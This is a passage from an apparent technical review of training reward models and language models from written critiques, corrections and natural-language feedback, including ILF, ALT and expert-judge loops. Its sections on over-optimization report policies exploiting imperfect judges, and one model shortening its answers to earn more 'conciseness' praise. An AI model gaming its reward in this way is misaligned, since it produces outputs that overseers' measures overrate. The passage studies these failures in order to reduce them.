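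Sumers and colleagues then built learners that reduce each message to a sentiment $\zeta$, from very negative to very positive, and a list $\mathbf{f}$ of the features it refers to. For example, "good job" refers to whatever the robot has just collected, and "top left" refers to the shapes in that corner. The learner then looks for reward weights $w$ that make $\mathbf{f}^{\top}w$ close to $\zeta$. The "literal" learner does only this, while the "pragmatic" learner also treats a message that just says "pink circles" as praise and lowers its estimate for every feature the teacher didn't mention.

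The researchers paired 148 new teachers with these learners or with a neural network trained on the earlier games. The pragmatic learner earned 42.8% of the maximum score, the literal one 34.7% and the network 35.0%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their scores.

Much of the pragmatic learner's success may depend on how it interprets what the user doesn't mention, and the right interpretation depends on the task. In the shoe shop, a customer who didn't mention colour was probably happy with brown. Yang and colleagues treat an unmentioned aspect as less urgent than the one the user named, whereas the pragmatic learner treats it as worthless. That would be a bad rule for a household robot, because owners seldom mention things they take for granted, such as wanting their plates unbroken.

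Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, came closer to comparing words with choices. They gave people hidden preferences over eight features of flights, such as airline and price. In each round, a person saw three flights and told an assistant which one they wanted. The messages were requests rather than corrections, but each carried two kinds of evidence. "The JetBlue flight" picks out one flight of the three, and it also suggests that the airline matters. Lin and colleagues model the probability of a message $u$ from a person with preferences $\theta$ as a mixture of the two:

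$$P(u\mid\theta)=\alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u\mid\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u\mid\theta)$$

The action term covers messages meant to get the right flight now, and the reward term covers messages that describe what people like in general. The researchers weighted the two equally.

Each model then had to pick the person's favourite from three new flights. The model that used only the implied choice of flight was right 52.8% of the time, the one that used only the description 57.8%, and the one that used both 59.1%. For comparison, a learner that knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the others would be right 60.2% of the time.

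This result doesn't quite show that words are better than choices, because the model had to infer the choice from the message and was right only 74% of the time. Having users click on their choice would have removed that error. Excluding rounds in which the model picked the wrong flight increased the combined model's lead over descriptions alone to about six points after six messages.

Descriptions helped most at the start, because people tended to mention their strongest preferences first and then repeat them. Implied choices kept adding information, since every choice is evidence about all eight features, including those people never mention. Jeon and colleagues' simulations had suggested a similar order, with comparisons most useful at the end.

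Even a clear message may not show how broadly a preference applies. Someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general, or may name the airline only to identify the flight. Lin and colleagues calculated that a model that always knew whether to rely on the choice or the description would reach 62.9%.

### Comparisons with a reason

Another way to combine choices and words is to have users explain the choices they make in comparisons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the person always picks the red box, and the reward model may learn to favor red. If the person adds that they chose the box because it is large, their explanation makes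 clear that the choice was based on size rather than color.

Their method splits each trajectory's vector into a part that lies along the vector for the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^{2}}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

Training requires the first part to explain the user's choice. The stricter of two versions also requires the second part to contribute the same reward to both trajectories. In simulated robot tasks, the method predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as competing methods when misleading cues such as colour changed. The strict version assumes that the stated reason is the only reason. If the user also liked red a little, training would suppress that preference. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend the looser version when a choice could have many different reasons.

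Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, have people watch two full attempts at a task, name the qualities that matter in their own words, such as "speed" or "carefulness", and say which attempt is better on each. This helps when neither attempt is better overall. For example, one robot may use the spatula to serve toast but drop it, while another delivers it safely with its bare gripper. A single vote would force the annotator to weigh hygiene against success, and would not record how they did so.

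In the toast task, 295 pairs yielded 1,477 comparisons on 41 different labels. Each comparison took about half as long as a single overall judgment, because the annotator gave about five answers after watching the videos once. Across four tasks on a real robot, the method beat the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points.

Some of this gain could come from having more labels. Torne and colleagues tested this in simulation by giving a rival method an equal number of overall comparisons. On a task of putting two objects into containers, the success rate was 84% with named qualities and 79% with overall comparisons, a difference within the margin of error. The advantage was much clearer when the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The recordings showed fast movements only towards the left peg and slow ones towards the right. Learning speed and destination separately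 let the robot combine them, and its throughput was about 60% higher than with overall comparisons.

In Yang and colleagues' method, the software has to work out from a phrase alone what a better trajectory would look like. Named qualities avoid this problem because the phrase only names the quality, and the user's choice shows which trajectory has more of it. The named-quality method doesn't establish how much of one quality the user would give up to gain more of another, and someone still has to set the target scores when the robot is in use.

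### Checking what the software has inferred

So far, the user has had to supply the reason. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), the software proposes a reason and the user corrects it. After someone chooses one film over another, the software may display that they "love" emotional depth and "aren't into" action. The user can then edit these statements, which corrects what the software has inferred about them rather than its output.

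To find qualities worth asking about, a language model lists reasons for choosing either option in many sample pairs. It groups the reasons into ten dimensions, such as humour or suspense for films and privacy or social harmony for moral dilemmas. The system then finds the direction in a 4,096-number representation of the options that corresponds to each dimension. This reduces a person's preferences to ten weights, $\theta$. The estimate is

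$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma\big((2y_t-1)\,u_t^{\top}\theta\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^{2}$$

Here $u_t$ describes how the two options in choice $t$ differ on the ten dimensions, and $y_t$ is 1 if the user picked the first option and 0 otherwise. The first term fits the choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. The second keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards $\bar\theta$, the preferences the user has confirmed or edited. The strength of this pull is set by $\mu$, and the edits have no effect when $\mu=0$.

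To calculate $\bar\theta$, the software averages the values that the user accepted for each dimension, counting each removal as zero. If it displays a liking for humour four times, each time with a value of 0.6, and the user accepts it three times and removes it once, the average is 0.45. The software then rescales this average to match the estimate from the choices. Removing a statement therefore weakens a preference but can't reverse it. A second version of the interface lets users pick one of five levels, from "skip" to "love", so they can also indicate that a preference is backwards.

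Wojtowicz and colleagues tested both versions with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. A third of the participants only chose, a third could accept or remove three statements after each choice, and a third could set the levels of three statements. They then predicted each choice from the same person's other choices, with and without the edits. The table shows how much the edits changed accuracy.

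| Kind of edit | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Set a level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The best of these gains is about one more correct prediction in 22, which is modest given how much information the edits could provide in principle. Accepting or removing each of three statements allows eight possible answers, or up to three bits, and setting each statement to one of five levels allows 125, or nearly seven bits. A pairwise choice provides at most one bit. In practice, people will often leave the proposed statements unchanged, and much of what they confirm is already implied by the choice they have just made.

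The comparison also doesn't account for the user's extra effort in making edits, because the baseline used the same 20 choices and ignored the edits. A fairer comparison would have let people use that time to make more choices. The learning curves suggest that extra choices could replace the edits, since the edits gave a large advantage after a few choices, but it shrank as more choices came in. Lin and colleagues' flight game showed the same pattern.

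The language model's ten dimensions produced larger gains, before any user edited anything. Among people who only made choices, using those dimensions instead of ten random directions raised accuracy by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random directions are a weak baseline, but a standard statistical method for compressing data did about as well as the named dimensions on films and somewhat worse on dilemmas. Another advantage of the named dimensions is that users can read them.

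In all four groups that made edits, people preferred the summary of their tastes that used the edits to the one that didn't. This was true even of the people who accepted or removed statements about films, whose edits didn't improve accuracy. They may have preferred the summary because it repeated statements they had approved a few minutes earlier. This result is a reason for caution about the survey scores in Yang and colleagues' trial, although those participants also rated what the robot did.

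The software can also give the edits too much weight. For dilemmas, predictions were most accurate when the edits had little weight. The live experiment had given them more, and Wojtowicz and colleagues concluded that this had pulled the estimates too far towards what people said about themselves.

### When and how a person steps in

Yang and colleagues' explicit comparison assumes that a correction means "the new version is better than the old one". Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, examine how much evidence such a translation preserves. The data come from physical interventions, not messages. While 120 people supervised a robot arm that was picking up and placing objects, they could stop it and show it a different path. The researchers used 876 of these interventions and translated each into comparisons in several ways:

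- The whole corrected path beats the rest of the path that the robot had planned.
- The corrected path beats the planned one at each of 30 matching points along the way.
- Before the intervention, each moment was better than the next, because the person was growing less satisfied until they stepped in.

A further version of the last idea lets the robot's behaviour improve up to some point before it gets worse.

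Nobody can observe what the participants really valued, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested the learned values indirectly, by using them to infer where a person wanted the object to go and to predict how soon that person would intervene. The table gives average errors from the runs they used to select the final models. Goal error measures how far the model's probabilities for the possible goals were from the correct ones, with zero as a perfect match.

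| Comparisons used | Goal error | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corrected path against whole planned path | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| Corrected against planned at 30 points | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Each moment before the intervention against the next | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |

The first and second rows use the same interventions and the same assumption that the person's path was better. Recording each intervention as a single comparison loses most of the information about where the two paths diverged, and the goal error is about ten times as high. Neither version uses what happened before the person stepped in, and both are worse at predicting the timing of interventions.

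Wang and Fitzgerald then trained one set of values on the 30-point comparisons and another on the moments before the intervention, and used both together. The combination did about as well as the better of the two methods on each task. It also worked about equally well for people whose interventions it hadn't trained on. Shuffling the order of the values over time made predictions of the next intervention worse, so the gradual decline before an intervention does seem to help predict it.

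Wang and Fitzgerald didn't use the learned values to control a robot, so these tests don't show that a robot would behave better with them. The training also relied on knowing each task's true goal, which a robot in someone's home would often have to find out.

All these translations leave out the other paths the person could have shown, which were informative in Jeon and colleagues' rug example. Yang and colleagues recover similar evidence from the phrases a user didn't say, but their users commented only after watching a whole trajectory, so their system learned nothing from timing. A person who interrupts a robot with "farther from the stove" provides both kinds of evidence, because the words rule out other complaints and the timing shows when the robot had come too close.

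## Rewriting a language model's answers from human critiques

A robot has to turn "farther from the stove" into movement, but a language model can use a critique as written, because the user can add it to the conversation and ask for a new answer. Revising an answer this way doesn't change the model, so the next user gets a first draft with the same fault.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a model on its own rewritten answers, so that it would produce the better version on the first try. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) named the method *imitation learning from language feedback* (ILF) and tested it on 5,000 Reddit posts. Both studies used versions of GPT-3, so their scores are outdated, but later researchers still use ILF as a baseline.

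### From critique to training data

In the 2023 study, the loop worked as follows:

1. A version of GPT-3 that could follow instructions wrote a summary of a post.
2. A person wrote a critique of the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. The model received the post, the draft and the critique, and wrote five refinements.
4. The researchers asked the model, in five different wordings, whether each refinement followed the critique. They kept the one with the highest average probability of "yes".
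5. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce that refinement from the post alone.

The model's input in step 5 doesn't include a critique, so the model learns to write the improved summary without one. Its new summaries can then go back to step 1 for another round.

Step 3 needed a large model. When the researchers asked models to delete particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the next largest version, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

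Step 4 helped only modestly. Evaluators preferred the selected refinement to a random one 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest refinement to a random one 65% of the time. Length probably helped because 77% of the critiques were about how well the summary covered the post, and a longer summary can cover more.

In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues picked whichever of the model's rewrites was closest in meaning to the feedback. They wrote the feedback themselves and had to say how to improve each summary, so their messages were mostly corrections. A correction such as "Mention that she lost her job" resembles the summary it asks for, but a criticism such as "this is misleading" doesn't. In 2023, hired annotators could phrase their critiques however they liked, and picking the rewrite closest to the feedback did no better than picking at random.

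### Why the researchers call it Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts from a prior belief and revises it in the light of evidence. Here the prior is the model's current tendency to write some summaries more often than others, and the evidence concerns which summaries people consider good. The model's new probability of writing summary $x$ should be

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) \propto \pi(x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x)$$

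where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the current model writes it. Suppose the model writes summary A 8% of the time and summary B 2% of the time, while the chance that people consider them good is 10% for A and 80% for B. The products are 0.8% and 1.6%, so the trained model should write B twice as often as A.

Nobody can score every possible summary, so Scheurer and colleagues estimate the target from a few candidates. Refinements make better candidates than fresh drafts, because they already take a critique into account. But some refinements are likelier to turn up than others, so each needs a weight that corrects for this:

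$$w(x) \propto \frac{e^{\beta R(x)}}{q(x)}$$

$R(x)$ is a quality score, $\beta$ sets how heavily the target weights high scores, and $q(x)$ is the probability that drafting, critiquing and refining produce $x$. Calculating $q(x)$ would require summing over every draft and critique that could have led to $x$. The researchers instead assume that $q(x)$ is the same for every refinement, reasoning that good human critiques make all refinements equally good.

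Selecting among the refinements helped, so they weren't equally good. But the assumption does little harm because the researchers also make $\beta$ extremely large. The highest-scoring of the five refinements then gets all the weight, whatever its $q(x)$, so in practice the method trains the model to imitate only that one.

A more important assumption is that the score measures quality. The model scores a refinement by whether it follows the critique, so a refinement that repeats a mistake in the critique will score well.

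### What 5,000 critiques achieved

For each post, an annotator compared two summaries, critiqued a third, and wrote an ideal summary. Evaluators then ranked the trained models' summaries of 698 new posts alongside human-written ones. The win rate is how often they preferred a model's summary to the human one, with ties counting as half.

| Training | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on selected refinements (ILF) | 31.3% |
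| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the original drafts | 27.3% |
| Starting model that wrote the drafts | 22.5% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the unrevised drafts raised the win rate to 27.3%, so more than half of ILF's gain over the starting model required no critiques. ILF's lead over training on human summaries is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points and the lead shrank to 0.6 points in a second set of rankings. However, ILF was also ahead with smaller training sets.

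Even a tie is surprising, because evaluators preferred the human summaries to the drafts 83% of the time, compared with 69% for the selected refinements. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that refinements are easier for the model to imitate. Before fine-tuning, the refinements were indeed more predictable to GPT-3 than the human summaries. Yet training on refinements moved the model further from its original behaviour than training on human summaries did, which the researchers hadn't expected.

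Annotators took about 183 seconds on average to write a critique, nearly as long as the 196 seconds they took to write an ideal summary. A comparison took them 62 seconds. At those rates, 5,000 critiques would take about 250 hours and 5,000 comparisons about 85.

The 2022 study reported a 51% win rate against human summaries from only 100 pieces of feedback. Reddit users had written those summaries for their own posts, and evaluators preferred the 2023 annotators' summaries to summaries of this kind 72% of the time. With 100 critiques, the 2023 method had a win rate of only 19.6%, lower than the starting model's.

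Repeating the loop had mixed results. In a small test with 100 critiques per round, the researchers trained GPT-3 on refinements from several rounds and compared it with a model trained on the same number of refinements from the first round alone. The multi-round model won 48.9% of the time after two rounds and 55.6% after three. When they instead kept training a single model from round to round, it did no better than the first-round model.

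ILF also improved code generation. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), it raised a 6.1-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate on basic Python problems by ten percentage points. Fine-tuning on programs that people had repaired by hand produced a smaller improvement.

### Adding comparisons

Scheurer and colleagues also trained a reward model on the annotators' 5,000 comparisons. The starting model generated 64 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best. This *best-of-64* method beat every fine-tuned model. In the second set of rankings, its win rate was 45.1%, against 36.0% for ILF. When the ILF model generated the 64 summaries, the win rate rose to 50.8%, level with the human summaries.

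Best-of-64 generates and scores 64 summaries for every request while ILF generates one, so this isn't a clean test of comparisons against critiques. A fairer comparison is between the two best-of-64 results, where the gain from ILF is 5.7 points. Even that may overstate the value of critiques, because the researchers didn't try best-of-64 with GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised drafts, which might have produced part of the same gain.

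The comparisons and the extra computation added 14.8 points to ILF. Comparisons also took the annotators a third of the time that written critiques did, so they seem to have been the better choice on this task when enough computation was available. Using both kinds of feedback still worked better than using either alone.

### How much the critique contributed

A model may improve a draft simply because someone asks it to try again. To check this, Scheurer and colleagues had the model refine summaries without seeing the critiques. They measured how often evaluators preferred the refinements to the drafts, and how often the refinements fixed the main problem described in the critique.

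| Version | Preferred to the draft | Fixed the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Refined without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refined with a critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refined with a critique, best of five selected | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Written by a person from scratch | 83.2% | 74.0% |

The critique raised the preference rate by 4.5 points and the rate of fixing the main problem by nearly 19 points. Much of the general improvement came from the model trying again, while the critique mainly affected which problem it fixed. The figures for human summaries are a rough upper limit, because the person who wrote each summary had also written the critique.

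A comparison between two revisions can miss whether the model did what the user asked. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that revisions made without feedback fixed fewer of the targeted problems, but a language-model judge preferred them in most settings.

Feedback made a larger difference in 2022, when it raised the preference rate from 50.3% to 60.5%. This fits the idea that a correction is more useful than an open-ended critique, but the evidence is weak because in 2022 the researchers both wrote the feedback and judged the results.

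ILF also learns nothing from refinements that fail. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of fine-tuning did worse than methods that also learn from failed refinements. One of those methods was their own form of self-distillation, which trains a model to answer without a critique as it would have answered with one.

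### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

A model can also learn from bad answers if they are labelled as bad. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALT, a method that puts the feedback on an answer in front of the prompt and trains the model to reproduce that answer. The model learns what kind of text goes with "very toxic" and what kind with "nontoxic". After training, engineers put "nontoxic" in front of every prompt. ALT repeats the process by generating new answers under the best label, labelling them and training the model again.

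For toxicity, the researchers sorted answers by an automatic score, split them into five equal groups, and gave each group a label. Each label carried at most 2.3 bits of information, all of it from the score.

Using words for the feedback still helped. Quark, an earlier method, works much like ALT but uses arbitrary symbols in place of words. The researchers had each model write 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded the toxicity of the worst one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.148 with Quark and 0.082 with ALT. The model had probably learned what "toxic" means in its original training, but it had to learn the meaning of Quark's symbols from scratch.

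Abadal Lloret and colleagues also report 62% less toxicity than with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. This figure is less reliable because PPO's result came from an earlier study, and the scoring service had since changed. Rescoring Quark's model with the newer version lowered its average from 0.196 to 0.148.

On summaries, GPT-4 preferred ALT's output to PPO's half the time, although ALT had trained on 19,000 prompts and PPO on 116,000. This test again used labels based on scores. When GPT-3.5 wrote free-form critiques instead, the summaries were no better after six rounds of training. The researchers suspect the critiques were too inconsistent, since they sometimes contradicted each other about the same summary.

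Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, made this approach work with free-form critiques. Their *feedback-conditional policy* aims to produce answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the answer would receive critique $c$. This is Bayes' rule again, with the critique as the evidence. To get a good answer, the user puts a favourable critique such as "Accurate and clear" before the question.

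In the first stage, the model trains on answers paired with their critiques, both favourable and unfavourable. In the second, it answers new questions with a favourable critique in the prompt, and GPT-5-nano critiques the results. The model then trains on each answer paired with GPT-5-nano's critique instead of the one in the prompt. For example, if the critique in the prompt was "correct and clear" but GPT-5-nano wrote "the second step is wrong", the answer becomes a training example of work with a wrong second step.

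Luo and colleagues tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter model and compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, which they ran with numerical scores from the same GPT-5-nano.

| Training | Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage only | 28.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 30.4% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |
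| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% |

Critiques therefore worked as well as scores, but not noticeably better. The method also relied partly on scores. The researchers used known solutions to select one correct and one incorrect answer per problem for the first stage, and numerical scores to identify favourable critiques.

The model learned to connect critiques with answers. On one benchmark, it solved 68.5% of problems when the prompt contained a favourable critique and 17.1% when it contained a harsh one. But when the favourable critiques included praise for conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, received more of that praise and shortened its answers further. Luo and colleagues stopped this by removing critiques that mentioned length.

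Luo and colleagues also had GPT-5-nano write like a casual user instead of an expert reviewer. In a smaller training set-up, this lowered average accuracy from 35.3% to 32.8%, still well above the untrained model. Real users may be less consistent than GPT-5-nano's imitation of them. General praise in the prompt also gives no information about what a particular user wants. Luo and colleagues suggest adding a few examples of that user's feedback, but leave this to future work.

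### Tying a critique to particular words

ILF and the feedback-conditional policy apply a critique to the whole answer, even if the critique concerns only three words. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) links the critique to the passages it is about. GPT-4o first critiques an answer, then quotes the good and bad passages. Training on these examples turns a smaller model into a reward model that writes critiques and marks passages itself.

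During reinforcement learning, each token gets a reward $\delta_t$ of +1 in a good passage, −1 in a bad one and 0 elsewhere. The basic update to the policy is

$$\sum_{t} \delta_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training makes the praised words more likely and the criticised ones less likely. The full algorithm also passes some of the credit or blame to earlier words, since they led to the praised or criticised passage. With only one score at the end of the text, the algorithm would have to spread the credit over all the words.

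Wang and colleagues compared Text2Grad with ILF and two methods that learn from comparisons, PPO (which uses a reward model) and DPO (which trains the policy directly on the comparisons). The summaries came from ILF's dataset. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording matches that of one written by a person.

| Method | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Python problems solved | Score on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests |
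|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7 |
| PPO | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| ILF | 0.259 | 62.3% | 30.1 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0% | 32.6 |

ILF roughly matched PPO on summaries and programs but did worse on general requests. Text2Grad scored highest on all three, though readers don't necessarily prefer a summary because it is similar to a human one. With human critiques, Text2Grad scored 0.286 on summaries, nearly as high as with GPT-4o's critiques.

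Text2Grad's success depends on marking the right passages. When GPT-4o marked passages without first explaining its reasons, the trained model solved 59.2% of the Python problems, down from 61.1% before training. When GPT-4o marked about 70% of the tokens in the summaries instead of about 30%, ROUGE-L fell to 0.196.

Omissions are harder to handle, because missing words can't receive a reward of −1. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a character's worry about rejection. GPT-4o marks "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the bad passages. Discouraging those words may make room for the missing point, but the update doesn't reward adding it. Most critiques in ILF's dataset were about coverage, so this problem is probably common.

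In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators mark the passages they like and dislike and explain why. The model rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and each version is paired with the next as a comparison. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary comparisons or on complete rewrites. Each pair isolates one change that the annotator asked for. However, the preferred answer in each pair is an edited copy of the other, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may not suit such pairs.

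## Training a reward model on written critiques

Imitation learning from language feedback uses each critique once, to improve the answer it is about. But a critique also contains information about how the critic judges answers in general. A reward model that learns this can score any number of answers the critic has never read.

Training a reward model on written critiques would help most where few people are qualified to judge. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) gives diplomacy and moral philosophy as examples. An expert can assess such work well but can't score the hundred thousand or so outputs that reinforcement learning may need. Ye and Benton therefore have the expert critique a small share of the outputs and train a weaker language model, the *judge*, as the reward model that scores the rest.

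They tried this on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote 1,000-word short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output it saw and then gave a score from 0 to 100. In both tasks, the judge and the policy started as the same model.

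### Over-optimization

The judge only approximates the expert. Training a policy against the judge usually raises scores from both at first. Later, the policy increasingly produces outputs that the judge overrates, so the judge's scores keep rising while the expert's fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect, called *over-optimization*, using one reward model in place of people and others trained to imitate it.

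More data delays the problem, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study reward models trained on $M$ comparisons. They find that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $K$ measures how far training may move the policy from its original behaviour. If $K$ is large enough not to matter, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%.

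Their proof assumes that someone chooses the pairs before learning anything about the rewards. Feedback collected during training doesn't have this restriction, because it can cover outputs that the reward model has just begun to score incorrectly. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) argues that, under certain conditions, training against a reward model naturally produces the examples that expose its errors.

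Ye and Benton's method takes advantage of this by repeating a cycle:

1. Train the policy against the judge.
2. Stop when over-optimization begins.
3. Have the expert critique a sample of the policy's latest outputs.
4. Update the judge with these critiques and return to step 1.

Deciding when to stop training also takes expert feedback. In one version, the expert scored 100 outputs after every 50 training steps, and training stopped if the average score had fallen by more than a standard deviation. Ye and Benton found that over-optimization was hard to reverse, so it matters to stop promptly.

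They also looked for a cheaper warning sign. Let $A_{\text{judge}}$ be the judge's score for an output minus its average score for other outputs on the same prompt. In a small training step, the expected change in the expert's score is roughly proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{judge}}\big]$$

where $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score. The expert's scores should therefore rise as long as the two agree, on average, about which outputs for a prompt are better. In practice, estimates of this kind were too optimistic and often predicted a rise while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that some failures, such as incoherent or overlong text, set in too suddenly for the approximation to capture.

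A further experiment supports the use of fresh critiques. Ye and Benton trained a new policy from scratch with each of the story judges from successive rounds. The judges agreed with the expert about equally well on early outputs, but the later judges were more accurate after several hundred steps. Policies trained with the second- and third-round judges did as well as one trained with the expert, while the policy trained with the first-round judge did not. The later judges had seen more critiques in total, but their similar accuracy on early outputs suggests that the timing of the critiques mattered too.

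### How much the judge could replace the expert

To find the best achievable result, Ye and Benton let the expert score every output during training. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. *Performance gap recovered* is the share of that improvement that a cheaper method achieves:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{s-s_0}{s_{\max}-s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the average expert score before training, $s$ is the score after training with the judge, and $s_{\max}$ is the score after training with the expert. If a judge raises the score for stories by 31 points, it recovers 31/39 of the gap, or about 80%. The measure comes from research in which weak models supervise stronger ones, where the starting point is the weak supervisor's own performance (*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2025).

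The table shows how much of the gap each method recovered and how many fewer expert samples it needed than training with the expert throughout.

| How the judge used the expert's critiques | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| As a grading guide in its prompt | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer samples | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
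| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The expert model wrote the grading guides by comparing its assessments of ten outputs with the judge's and drafting instructions to bring the two closer together. The researchers generated several guides and kept the three that agreed best with the expert on a larger sample. This selection and the checks for over-optimization took most of the expert's effort. Later rounds of guides added little. For research plans, the guides did no better than the judge's original prompt, so the 35% in the table isn't an improvement.

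Fine-tuning trained the judge to write the expert's whole assessment, including the critique, the reasons for the score and the score itself. The first batch had to be large, because training on a small number of assessments made the story judge agree with the expert less than it had before fine-tuning. The smallest run for stories started with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 per round.

Even a twentyfold reduction leaves about 7,500 assessments. Writing that many critiques would take 380 hours at the pace of Scheurer and colleagues' annotators, who critiqued short summaries, and a 1,000-word story takes longer to read. Choosing the outputs more carefully might reduce the number, but when Ye and Benton selected outputs on which the judge was unsure or disagreed with the expert, the resulting grading guides were no better than those from randomly selected outputs.

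### Critiques without scores, and scores without critiques

Each assessment contained both a critique and a score. To test them separately on the story task, Ye and Benton first removed the critiques and trained a judge to predict only the scores, using as many examples as in their largest run. Over-optimization began within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the judge's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again. The judge trained on full assessments went 800 steps between updates and still recovered the whole gap.

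This may be because a score contains so little information. When the expert model graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of four to five points. If the stories' underlying quality had a standard deviation of 15 points, a single score would provide only about 1.8 bits. It also wouldn't show whether the ending or the dialogue lowered the score. A judge that sees only scores has to infer this from patterns across many stories, and it may learn to rely on an irrelevant feature, like the reward model in Hwang and colleagues' example that learned to favour red boxes.

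Ye and Benton then kept the critiques and removed the scores. They used a form of self-distillation:

1. The judge reads a story together with the expert's critique, then writes its own assessment and score.
2. The researchers discard any assessment that mentions the expert's critique.
3. They train the judge to produce the remaining assessments from the story alone.

This judge closed about 80% of the gap, the same as a judge trained on an equal number of complete assessments. Experts who write critiques may therefore not need to give scores.

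The comparison between critiques and scores doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques, because the judge trained only on scores produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first. Reasoning before scoring may explain some of their robustness, regardless of what they learned from the expert. A better control would also write an assessment but learn only from whether its score was right.

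Ye and Benton's experiment has other limitations. They ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was a language model that wrote long critiques in a fixed format, whereas people would probably write shorter, less consistent ones. The same model also evaluated the final results, and language-model judges can fail to notice whether an answer fixes what a user complained about.

Ye and Benton's experiment also doesn't compare critiques with pairwise comparisons. People can make about three comparisons in the time it takes to write one critique, so a practical test would compare a judge trained on 3,000 critiques with one trained on 9,000 comparisons.

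### Right choices for unsound reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) comes closer to the missing control. It studies *generative reward models*, which write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. Engineers usually train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for choosing the same answer as a person did.

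A judge that guesses will pick the person's preferred answer, and earn this reward, half the time, whatever its critique says. In one of the paper's examples, a person prefers the first of two answers about the French Revolution because the second contains historical errors. The judge also chooses the first, but its critique describes both answers as factually correct and praises the first for its structure. Ordinary training would reinforce that critique, and the judge might later prefer a well-structured answer full of mistakes. The risk is lower for maths problems, since unsound reasoning rarely leads to the right number.

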